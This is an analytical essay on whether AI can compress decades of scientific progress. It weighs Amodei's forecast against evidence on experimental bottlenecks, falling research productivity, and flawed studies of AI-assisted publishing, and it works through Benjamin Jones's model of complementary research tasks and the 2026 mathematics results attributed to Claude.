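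In July 2026, Dario Amodei told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*, he restated the estimate on X in August and said he expected early signs of progress within months. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he again said that sufficiently powerful AI working with people could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. According to Expansión's *La IA “te necesita”* (2026), he added that results were still preliminary and that experiments and clinical trials take time.

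The slow start does not refute the forecast, because his five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. For the same reason, his continued confidence adds little evidence for the forecast. He also runs a company that would profit if investors and customers believed it.

Early projects mostly test a narrower claim. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents that work on analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can make research projects take years. This work is useful, but it is much less than what the virtual biologist in Amodei's essay would do. If these tasks became many times faster but the projects took nearly as long as before, that would suggest that the experiments were the main constraint.

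### Missing tools and data

McCarty, a founding editor of the publisher Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but doubts that biology could make full use of such an AI today. *Escherichia coli* is the most widely studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have no known function. Current instruments capture only a small fraction of a cell's molecules at once, and most record only a single moment, even though cells change constantly. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene put into *E. coli* will produce a working protein. When researchers deleted the major gene Akt1 in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest appeared entirely normal.

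McCarty thinks biologists first need faster experiments and better measurements, which would let them train more capable AI. He says Amodei mostly skips the general tools this requires. Amodei thinks AI could build them. Most of the major discoveries on his list are tools, and he expects a virtual biologist to invent more. McCarty agrees that AI would probably help but thinks people could solve these problems without it.

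Part of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of AI in mind. A learned model of the cell first needs many measurements, but a general reasoner can start from the existing literature and plan the next experiment, as a human biologist does. The shortage of data is therefore a much stronger objection to the learned model than to Amodei's virtual biologist.

How quickly AI could supply the missing tools depends on whether they require new ideas or new equipment. In expansion microscopy, researchers insert a gel into a specimen and make it swell, so that a microscope can show details it would otherwise miss. The method, which now resolves details of about one nanometre, came from a clever idea about the specimen, and more intelligence might bring such ideas sooner. Cryo-electron tomography, which builds three-dimensional images of frozen cells, needs an electron microscope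 and an ion beam that shaves each cell to less than 300 nanometres thick. An AI could improve the design, but somebody would still have to build and test the equipment. Amodei counts the design of microscopes among the delays that make a century of progress in one year unlikely.

Even with good instruments, researchers may not think to record the information that matters. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques notes that to find the cause, a robot would have had to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not have been there.

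## The view that AI will add research output faster than knowledge

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that enough extra research effort will bring extra progress, even if each addition brings less than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think research effort could grow a lot while progress gets no faster or even slows. Their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* compares AI tools for producing papers to new highway lanes that only bring more cars to a toll booth, where the real delay is.

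### Papers and progress

The number of scientific papers doubles about every 12 years, and research spending by the seven largest funding countries quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor collect several signs that progress has not kept up. The number of distinct phrases in paper titles, a rough measure of how many ideas scientists are working on, stopped growing in the early 2000s. Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people were doing research by then. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 the share had fallen to 50%.

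The Nobel evidence has other explanations. The survey compared only the winners, so it measured how good the best discoveries were and not how many good ones there were. The longer wait for a prize might even be a sign of success, because the Nobel committees award the same number of science prizes each year, and the wait would grow if worthy discoveries became more common.

### Falling research productivity

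Economists have measured the decline more directly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers needed to achieve it. It measures the number of researchers by how many skilled workers the research spending could have hired. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up that pace for decades, but it came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so its research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

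This is a fall of about 6.8% a year, according to the 2017 working-paper version, which also reports that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and around 10% a year for the average American company in its sample. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Growth in productivity (output per unit of labour and equipment) slowed somewhat over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

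The size of the decline depends on measuring research output as percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chip density had already doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, to some 32 million times its starting level, so it is not surprising that the next doubling needed more people. That doubling added about 32 million times as many transistors as the first. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each one added nearly two million times as many transistors.

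In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy replies that people care about the rate of improvement, because they are used to computers doubling in speed every few years. Researchers also have much better tools than in the 1970s, which should have helped them keep up the pace without such a large increase in numbers. Clancy doubts that the measured decline in productivity arises only because researchers now pursue goals the measurements miss, such as crops that survive drought. Research effort on corn rose between 6- and 20-fold, so the share devoted to higher yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% for productivity to have stayed constant. The decline is not universal, since wheat and cotton yields rose at a steady rate for long periods with roughly constant research effort.

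These findings support only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If each researcher achieves less, a field needs more researchers to keep its pace, and AI could supply them. MacAskill and Moorhouse already include such diminishing returns in their forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on the claim that the way science produces papers itself slows progress. They doubt that researchers are just running out of easy discoveries, because new tools keep opening new fields. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell across the whole economy, where new fields should have offset the decline. They also found a decline in chip companies, where pressure to publish cannot explain much of it because these companies make money from better chips, not papers.

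### How more papers could slow a field

Scientists can read only a limited number of papers a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes very many papers, readers concentrate on those that are already widely cited. An unfamiliar idea is then less likely to reach enough people, so working on one becomes riskier. Universities increase the risk by judging researchers on how many papers they publish, which is easier to measure than progress. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Peter Higgs said he would not have been productive enough to get a job in modern academia. If AI makes papers easier to write, researchers under this pressure will write more of them, and new ideas will be harder to notice.

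However, an AI agent that searched the whole literature might find a useful result in a paper that hardly anyone had cited. It could also make the problem worse by recommending the same famous papers to everyone, which Narayanan and Kapoor think Google Scholar already does.

They also expect AI to add errors. Most scientists have little training in software engineering, and peer reviewers rarely check the code behind a paper, often because they can't get it. Of 1,800 biomedical papers that promised to share their data and code, 93% did not. Even before chatbots, mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. This shows that the same kinds of mistake can spread across many fields before anyone notices, though it does not give an error rate for science as a whole. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced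 a tool doctors could use.

A model that predicts well can also prolong belief in a wrong theory. Ancient astronomers believed that the planets circled the Earth, and they corrected their predictions by adding small circles, called epicycles, to each planet's path. The predictions became so accurate that the rival theory, which put the Sun at the centre, won because it was simpler rather than because it was more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI could supply the equivalent of epicycles in many fields. They cite an experiment in which a model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well but had not learned the law of gravity. How much this matters depends on what people want from the research. A chemist who needs a protein's shape can use AlphaFold's prediction without a theory of how proteins fold, but somebody trying to replace a mistaken theory needs more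 than good predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last concern is that AI could solve problems without improving anyone's understanding of them. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians advised students to avoid the field, though he thought plenty of good questions remained. His proofs were hard for newcomers to follow, and mathematicians earn credit mostly for proving theorems, so few people had a reason to learn the subject. Thurston believed neighbouring areas advanced more slowly as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in other work, such as weather forecasting, the result matters more than the understanding.

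### What scientists who use AI publish

The largest study of AI's effect on research is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41,298,433 papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods, and checked its results against the judgement of 12 experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

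Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same field and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. After 1,000 repetitions, the typical distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards popular problems with plentiful data, where they work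 in parallel without building much on each other's results.

The comparison of topics shows that a sample of AI papers covers less ground than an equally large sample of other papers, not that science as a whole has narrowed. If scientists write the AI papers in addition to the papers they would have written anyway, the total range of topics stays the same or grows, and it shrinks only if AI draws people away from other topics. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) adds that a narrower focus need not be bad, and Hao and colleagues themselves say that it can help scientists replicate results and find practical solutions. They also found almost no correlation between the range of topics in a subfield and either its citations or its novelty.

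The figures for individual scientists have a larger problem. The study counts scientists as AI users if they have published at least one AI paper, so people who publish a lot are more likely to qualify. Suppose AI had no effect and a random 0.75% of papers used it. A scientist with ten papers would have a 7% chance of counting as a user, and one with 100 papers a 53% chance. The users would then appear far more productive than other scientists. Scientists with more money, larger groups or more ambition may also be quicker to adopt new methods.

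A fairer comparison, in the supplement to the preprint by Hao and colleagues (2024), matches 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had done similarly well up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations. The gap in papers falls from about 200% to about 10%. Even 10% may be too high, because the comparison group excludes anyone who used AI later, and scientists who go on to write many papers are more likely to use AI in at least one of them.

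A similar flaw affects evidence on chatbots. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied whether researchers posted more papers online after they began writing with language models. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), they had a model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then used the differences in wording to flag later papers that contained AI-written text. The share of papers flagged rose from zero to around 30% by the end of 2024. They dated each researcher's adoption of AI to the month of that person's first flagged paper, and output appeared to rise afterwards.

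*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that this method produces an apparent rise in output even if AI has no effect. Suppose the detector flags each paper with a probability of 20%, whoever wrote it. It will flag at least one paper in 20% of the months in which a researcher posts one paper, but in 67% of the months in which the researcher posts five. The month before the first flagged paper contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be a low-output month. Later months are ordinary, so output appears to rise.

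Renault and colleagues repeated the original analysis and found an average rise in output of about 43%. When they replaced the detector with random flags, they found a rise of about 35%. Flagging papers whose abstracts contained a common word ("data", "paper" or "find") gave about 45%. With the original detector, they also found a rise of about 12% in the years before ChatGPT existed. They argue only that this method cannot show an effect of AI on output, not that there is no effect.

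These corrections weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case as well as the optimists'. If AI has raised each scientist's output by 10% rather than 200%, it has so far led to far fewer extra papers than the headline figures suggest.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

AI can now propose explanations much faster than laboratories can test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes this as a validation bottleneck. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads, and found that some of the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new species. Before the team published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI agent for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked the correct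 one first.

Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already done the experiments. If he had received the list ten years earlier, he might have avoided years of work on worse ideas. But he would still have had to test the first hypothesis before believing it, and perhaps the other four as well.

The benefit of such a system therefore depends on how well it ranks its ideas. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and one in 20 is correct, so it makes one discovery every two years. If AI supplies 10,000 more hypotheses of the same quality, the rate of discovery stays the same. But if AI picks hypotheses of which one in four is correct, the laboratory makes five discoveries every two years. Its work as a whole is then five times as fast, although each test takes as long as before.

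Google DeepMind gives one example of better selection. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of the AI's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If two of the five drugs were going to work, both would be among the AI's three by chance 30% of the time.

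A good ranking also requires an AI to estimate accurately when it is likely to be wrong. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a protein structure it predicts, so researchers know when to use another method. Google DeepMind says nobody has solved this problem for open-ended scientific reasoning, where one invented claim on page ten can make a whole report useless. Agents tuned to be careful tend to produce more conventional ideas, and tuning them for originality leads to more mistakes.

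Computers can check many mathematical proofs, though people may still struggle to absorb them. Most other fields need experiments, and many scientists already have trouble getting enough time on shared equipment. In drug development, much of the backlog arises before human trials. Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more experimental facilities and automated laboratories, but it accepts that these suit only some fields and that automation does not make cells grow faster. The company sells AI and would benefit from public spending on its use. Its admission that testing lags behind is more persuasive because the lag limits what its own product can achieve.

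### Remedies and replies

Narayanan and Kapoor propose that universities give more credit for work that is hard to automate, such as new theories, and less for individual findings. They want funders to spend more on metascience, the study of how research works, which now receives a fraction of a percent of science funding. They oppose further incentives to adopt AI because scientists are already adopting it quickly. They ask AI developers to build tools that find errors in scientific code. Developers usually test a literature-search tool by whether it saves time, but Narayanan and Kapoor would also test whether its users understand their field better and whether the whole field ends up reading the same few papers.

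They admit that reform is difficult. Scientists would learn to game any new measure, and universities have to decide whom to hire long before anyone knows whose work mattered. An economics blog post, *Evidence that artificial intelligence is increasing the impact, but narrowing the scope* (2026), compares the situation to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everybody worse off. A scientist who gave up AI for the sake of the field would fall behind colleagues who kept using it. Narayanan and Kapoor see one hopeful possibility, that if AI makes papers easy enough to produce, universities may have to stop counting them.

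AI could also take on much of the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use it to look for mistakes in published papers. Google DeepMind suggests that peer reviewers begin with error detection, where agents are likely to be strong. An AI can rerun an analysis, test the code and notice when a table does not add up. It cannot tell from a manuscript that somebody mislabelled the samples, or find out whether an experiment would give the same result again unless someone repeats it. AI checking would therefore help more with the large number of faulty papers than with the shortage of experiments.

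A more basic reply is that most of this evidence comes from earlier technology. The methods that Hao and colleagues found most often include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which can sort data or recognise images but cannot plan a study. Their results for papers published since 2023 show a similar pattern, but they call these results preliminary. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that it discusses AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the leaders of AI companies are making predictions about very different future systems.

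An AI that could run whole projects would remove some of the problems the essay describes. It could test its software properly, read every relevant paper and pursue an unfashionable idea without risking a career. But the people directing it would still compete for jobs and grants, and might ask it for whatever their institutions reward.

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, expects large gains eventually but thinks institutions will have to change first. He compares AI with office computers, which companies bought in large numbers in the 1980s without any measurable rise in productivity. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, after companies had retrained their staff and reorganised work around the machines. He points out that a successful grant application in biomedical research takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. If funders decided within four weeks, they would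 save most projects about a year, whether or not the scientists used AI.

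## How strongly the slow steps hold back the rest

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that enough extra thinking can make up for slow experiments, whereas Amdahl's law caps what faster thinking can add. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, sets out to measure what Amodei called the marginal returns to intelligence. Jones's formula allows for both possibilities, and which one applies depends mainly on a single number in it.

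### Jones's formula

Jones starts with an outcome that researchers want to improve, such as how long people live with a heart disease. He writes its level as Z and imagines the research tasks laid out along a line from 0 to 1. The speed at which Z improves is

dZ/dt = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

Here r(j) is how much of task j gets done, and the part in square brackets, with its exponent, is an average across all the tasks. The constant ζ only sets the scale. The exponent φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, which matters mostly over longer periods.

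In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some. "Machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The amount of a task that gets done is the number of machines or people working on it multiplied by their productivity. A research team divides a fixed budget among the tasks so that Z rises as fast as possible. It uses a machine only where the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a person would, so making AI cheaper has the same effect as making it more capable.

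AI's contribution then depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that machines do (γ), their average productivity at those tasks (M), and a complementarity parameter (θ), which describes how far doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another.

### Averages that favour the weakest part

Several familiar averages are special cases of the formula. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with a productivity of 1, and AI raises the productivity of one task to 100 or to infinity.

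| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 100 | Average of 1 and infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 | Infinite |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 | Infinite |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minus infinity | The smaller number | 1 | 1 |

When θ is zero or above, enough of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. When θ is below zero, there is a limit to how much it can make up, and that limit gets lower as θ becomes more negative.

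At θ = −1 the formula reduces to 1 / ∫ (1/r) dj. If r is the speed of a task, 1/r is the time it takes. The formula adds up these times and inverts the total to get the speed of the whole, as in Amdahl's law. When half the tasks take no time, the whole goes twice as fast.

In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) contrasted exams with rockets. A student who answers 98% of exam questions correctly gets 98%, because examiners take an arithmetic mean, but a rocket with 98% of its parts working may not fly. Jones thinks most research is closer to the rocket, and he warns that AI benchmarks scored like exams can make a system look more useful for research than it is.

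### How much AI could add

According to the American and international figures that Jones uses, about two thirds of research spending goes on people. He therefore puts the share spent on machines at one third, although much of that third pays for buildings and materials.

Suppose θ is −1 and the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, which take a third of the budget. At this value of θ, a task's share of the budget equals the share of time it would have in Amdahl's law, so removing the machine tasks' third of the time makes research 1.5 times faster. Those tasks also no longer cost anything, so the team can spend its whole budget on the human tasks instead of two thirds of it. This lets the team do 1.5 times as much of the human work, and the two gains together make research 2.25 times faster.

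But AI would not replace telescopes or centrifuges. If it does only half of the machine tasks, even infinitely good AI removes only a sixth of the spending. Each gain is then a factor of 1.2, and progress is 1.44 times as fast.

For larger gains, AI has to take over work that people do now. Let *s* be the share of spending on machines and ρ the fraction of today's human tasks that people keep. As the machines become infinitely good, the rate of progress rises by at most

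1 / [ρ(1 − s)]^(1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1)

With θ = −1, b is one half, so the exponent is 2. If AI takes over 25% of the human tasks, the tasks left to people account for 0.75 × 2/3, or one half, of the original spending, and the limit is 2 squared, or 4. If AI takes over 90%, that share falls to 0.1 × 2/3, or one fifteenth, and the limit rises to 15 squared, or 225.

Jones sets the threshold for "transformative" AI at a tenfold rise, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by roughly 10 to 20 times. A tenfold rise requires ρ × 2/3 to be no more than 1/√10, or 0.316, so ρ can be at most about 0.47. AI therefore has to take over at least about 53% of human research tasks before a tenfold rise is possible, however good it is at them.

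| Tasks that infinitely good machines do | Original spending on the other tasks | Gain from removing tasks | Gain from moving money | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 83% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| All present machine tasks | 67% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 53% of human tasks | 32% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
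| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 15 | 15 | 225 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 18 |

The last row applies Jones's method to a case he mentions but does not calculate. The figure of 225 assumes that every machine, including particle accelerators, becomes infinitely good. If AI took over the same 90% of human tasks but the equipment that accounts for half of present machine spending did not improve, the limit would fall to about 18.

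Limits on machine productivity matter less as AI takes over more research tasks. Jones assumes that machines now do half of all research tasks. If AI took over 60% of the remaining tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive for progress to rise tenfold, but only about ten times as productive if AI took over 80%.

He also considers machines that spread to every task without getting any better. His starting figures imply that machines are now about four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do, which are half of the total. In his model, if machines had that same advantage at every task, progress would rise 2.25 times, the same as if they became infinitely good at only the half they do now.

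Amodei's forecast therefore depends more on how many tasks AI can do than on how brilliant it is. Jones concludes that if θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, a "country of geniuses" will not bring a tenfold rise. Some fields could well meet this condition, although the biomedical researchers in Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey spent most of their project time on cognitive tasks.

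### Evidence for θ near −1

These results depend heavily on θ. For a tenfold rise to become possible, AI would have to take over about 30% of human tasks if θ is −0.5, and 68% if θ is −2.

Jones takes his value from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a formula like the one above separately to each of hundreds of fields of science and technology. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

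Their study, however, varied the people in a team, not the machines. At θ = −1, a team of two whose individual records score 10 and 90 does about as well as one whose members both score 18, while an arithmetic mean would give 50. This is good evidence that a strong colleague cannot fully make up for a weak one, but much weaker evidence about whether plenty of reasoning can make up for too few experiments.

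The estimate could understate or overstate the bottleneck between thinking and experiment. Two scientists can do parts of each other's work, while reasoning cannot produce a blood sample, so this bottleneck may be stronger than the one between colleagues. But it may be weaker, because a strong scientist has limited time to help a weak colleague, and an AI that could run as a million copies would not have that limit. The estimate also comes from ordinary differences between people, but Jones uses it to predict what would happen if some inputs became infinitely productive. Nobody has observed whether θ stays the same at that extreme.

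Jones supports the estimate with examples of tools that improved enormously. The matrix calculations behind one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does them in a minute. Economists do not seem to be learning about the economy anywhere near that much faster, though he concedes that the rate of progress in economics is hard to measure. Telescopes and microscopes let people see things that the naked eye cannot, but astronomers still cannot explain dark matter.

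He also points out in his talk that computers now do about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as they did five decades ago, while productivity across the economy has only about tripled. This shows that an enormous improvement in one input can have a modest effect, but it doesn't show that θ is negative. If θ were zero, so that there was no ceiling, and computing made up a steady 3% of costs, a 10^17-fold improvement would multiply productivity by 10^(17 × 0.03), or about 3.2. Computing's small share of costs can therefore explain the modest effect as well as a strong bottleneck can.

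A better test would vary the inputs that AI is going to change. Jones suggests using AI benchmarks for this. One of them, PaperBench, splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can each be graded. Researchers could vary how much work people or AI put into some of the tasks and measure the effect on the final result. This would give a value of θ for that kind of research, which might be quite different from the value for cancer drugs.

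### A second bottleneck in the economy

Faster research in some fields need not make people much richer. An economy combines the results of many kinds of research, and Jones argues that slow sectors hold it back just as slow tasks hold back a project. He calls this the "double bottleneck".

This is an old idea in economics, known as Baumol's cost disease. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on things that have hardly improved. A combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, but a restaurant needs about as many cooks and waiters as it did 50 years ago. If half the economy became ten times as productive while the other half stayed the same, the overall gain, calculated as a harmonic mean, would be about 1.8 times.

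Health works similarly, because people need all of their vital organs. If every cancer were cured, heart disease and dementia would still limit how long people live.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, and Christopher Tonetti applied this reasoning to the whole American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people. On this account, automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, so the gains build up only as fast as tasks are automated.

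Their model produces very gradual growth, with output only 4% above its normal path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) in *AI in Science*. They also report Charles Jones's estimate that infinitely productive automation of all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 50%. Amdahl's law gives the same factor of 1.5 when a third of the time disappears. The 50% gain is a one-time rise in the level of output, not a faster rate of growth every year.

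Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI company leaders to these weak links. But much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will take over the tasks. In the fastest scenario Charles Jones considers, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects earlier automation and so predicts growth of at least 30% by then. Someone could accept a θ of −1 and still hold that view. Jones (2026) himself writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

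The second bottleneck limits how much research raises incomes and lifespans, but it does not slow any particular science. If AI made battery research ten times faster, better batteries would arrive ten times sooner even if haircuts still took as long as they do now.

### The first years and the later ones

Benjamin Jones's multiples all apply to the moment when AI improves. Later progress depends on φ, which is negative if each advance makes the next one harder and positive if it makes the next one easier.

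For outcomes that people judge by percentage growth, such as computer power or income, the initial surge in growth fades whenever φ is below 1. Suppose φ is zero and AI makes progress ten times faster. A technology that had been gaining one unit a year now gains ten every year. Once it is ten times as good as it was at the start, gaining ten units a year is the same percentage growth as gaining one originally was. Jones cites Bloom and colleagues' work on falling research productivity as evidence that φ is below 1 both for computer chips and for the economy as a whole.

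This calculation treats the improvement in AI as a single jump. If AI kept improving or taking over more tasks, each advance would bring another surge, and growth could stay high as long as the advances continued.

A modest rise in growth would still matter a great deal if it lasted. In one of Jones's examples, AI raises American productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, which is about 1.44 times as fast and matches his most limited case. After 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%.

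### Money cannot shorten a wait

Jones measures progress per dollar, not the time it takes to get a result. The limit of 225 in his model is the product of two factors of 15, one of which comes from moving money to the tasks that remain. To reach that limit, the team must spend 15 times as much on each of those tasks and get 15 times as much done. That is reasonable if the task is testing compounds, because 15 laboratories can test 15 times as many as one, but not if the task is waiting three months to see whether a treatment has worked.

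When the remaining tasks consist of waiting, the only gain comes from removing the other tasks. The limit of 4 falls to 2, and the limit of 225 falls to 15. To speed up one project tenfold, AI would have to take over about 85% of human tasks instead of 53%.

Even these figures may be too high, because the model weighs each task by its cost, and waiting is often cheap. Hebenstreit and colleagues give the example of a 36-month project that includes three months of biological waiting. Running a freezer or an incubator for those three months would add very little to the budget, but the wait prevents the project from going more than 12 times faster.

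Lower costs can still help a field whose projects do not depend on one another, because if each project costs a tenth as much, a funder can pay for ten times as many at once. Someone waiting for one particular treatment would not necessarily get it any sooner. Jones's figures therefore fit Amodei's picture of many parallel discoveries much better than they fit a chain in which each discovery depends on the last.

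### Prices, budgets and people

Jones also holds wages, machine prices and the research budget constant. His reason is that research makes up only about 3% of the economy, so changes within it should not move prices much. He accepts that prices could shift if AI transformed many other industries too.

A bigger budget would raise Jones's figures. In the formula, doubling a field's funding doubles its progress, so a field with a limit of 4 could go up to eight times faster. Funders might well be willing to pay for this, because research becomes a better investment compared with everything else when each dollar produces four times as much progress. Jones also says in his talk that governments already spend far too little on research.

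Shortages of staff and equipment would lower these figures. For simplicity, Jones assumes that people are equally productive at every task. In the 90% case, the statisticians and programmers whom AI had replaced would all have to move to the remaining tenth of the work and do it as well as those already there. The team would also have to hire half as many people again. If the remaining work were surgery on mice, few of these people could start straight away, and laboratories would bid up the wages of those who could. The extra money would then buy much less than 15 times as much surgery. Over a decade, though, universities could train more people, or engineers could build robots for the job.

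### A list of tasks that can change

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object more to the idea that research consists of a fixed list of tasks than to the value of θ. Most of the methods they describe for getting round a slow test involve replacing the slow task or doing without it. In Jones's formula, AI can take over a task or do it better, but the average always includes every task.

Some of this objection fits into Jones's model. When AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape accurately enough, a machine has in effect taken over a laboratory task, and γ goes up. How much experimental work could move onto computers this way depends on how well it can be simulated, which the formula doesn't address. Jones doubts that AlphaFold has sped up drug design very much, because most of the later steps are still experiments.

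Better thinking can also make each experiment worth more. Agrawal and colleagues split research into four stages: scientists generate questions, then ideas, then designs, and finally test them. They model the productivity of science by multiplying the productivities of the four stages, so doubling any one doubles the total. Taken literally, this means no stage ever limits the gains from improving the others. That is a much weaker bottleneck than a harmonic mean implies, although they also expect slow stages such as clinical trials to reduce the gains.

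Which formula is right depends on whether better thinking saves time or improves the choice of hypotheses. The times of successive steps add up, so speeding up one step soon stops helping. But the number of discoveries a laboratory makes is the number of tests it runs multiplied by the share that succeed, so better-chosen hypotheses raise the total even if no test runs faster. That share cannot exceed 100%, so the laboratory in the earlier example, where one hypothesis in 20 was correct, could raise its discovery rate at most 20-fold this way. A field in which most experiments already succeed would have much less to gain.

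New tools can also create new tasks for people, so automation does not always reduce the work left for them. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, pointed to particle physics, where computers radically improved some of the main tasks but people still do a large share of the important work. Jones expects AI to add the task of checking its work where a single mistake can ruin a project. He thinks AI will take over much more of research if it learns to do this checking reliably itself.

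## Mathematics and AI research, where experiments need no laboratory

If physical experiments are the main limit on the speed of science, research should speed up most in fields that don't need them. Mathematicians need only reasoning and a way to check it. AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so they wait for training runs rather than for cells to grow or patients to respond. In 2026 both fields moved faster than most forecasters had expected.

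### The results of autumn 2026

The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann thought that all the zeros, apart from those at the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI model. He chose the direction, and Claude did most of the work in the final stage. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to last until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested only a month earlier that people and AI might solve it by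 2050.

On 2 December, Anthropic released a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, which *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) calls one of the oldest in mathematics. The problem concerns linear operators, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of matrices. Every complex matrix larger than one by one maps some smaller subspace into itself, because it has an eigenvector. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles) does the same, and Claude constructed one that does not.

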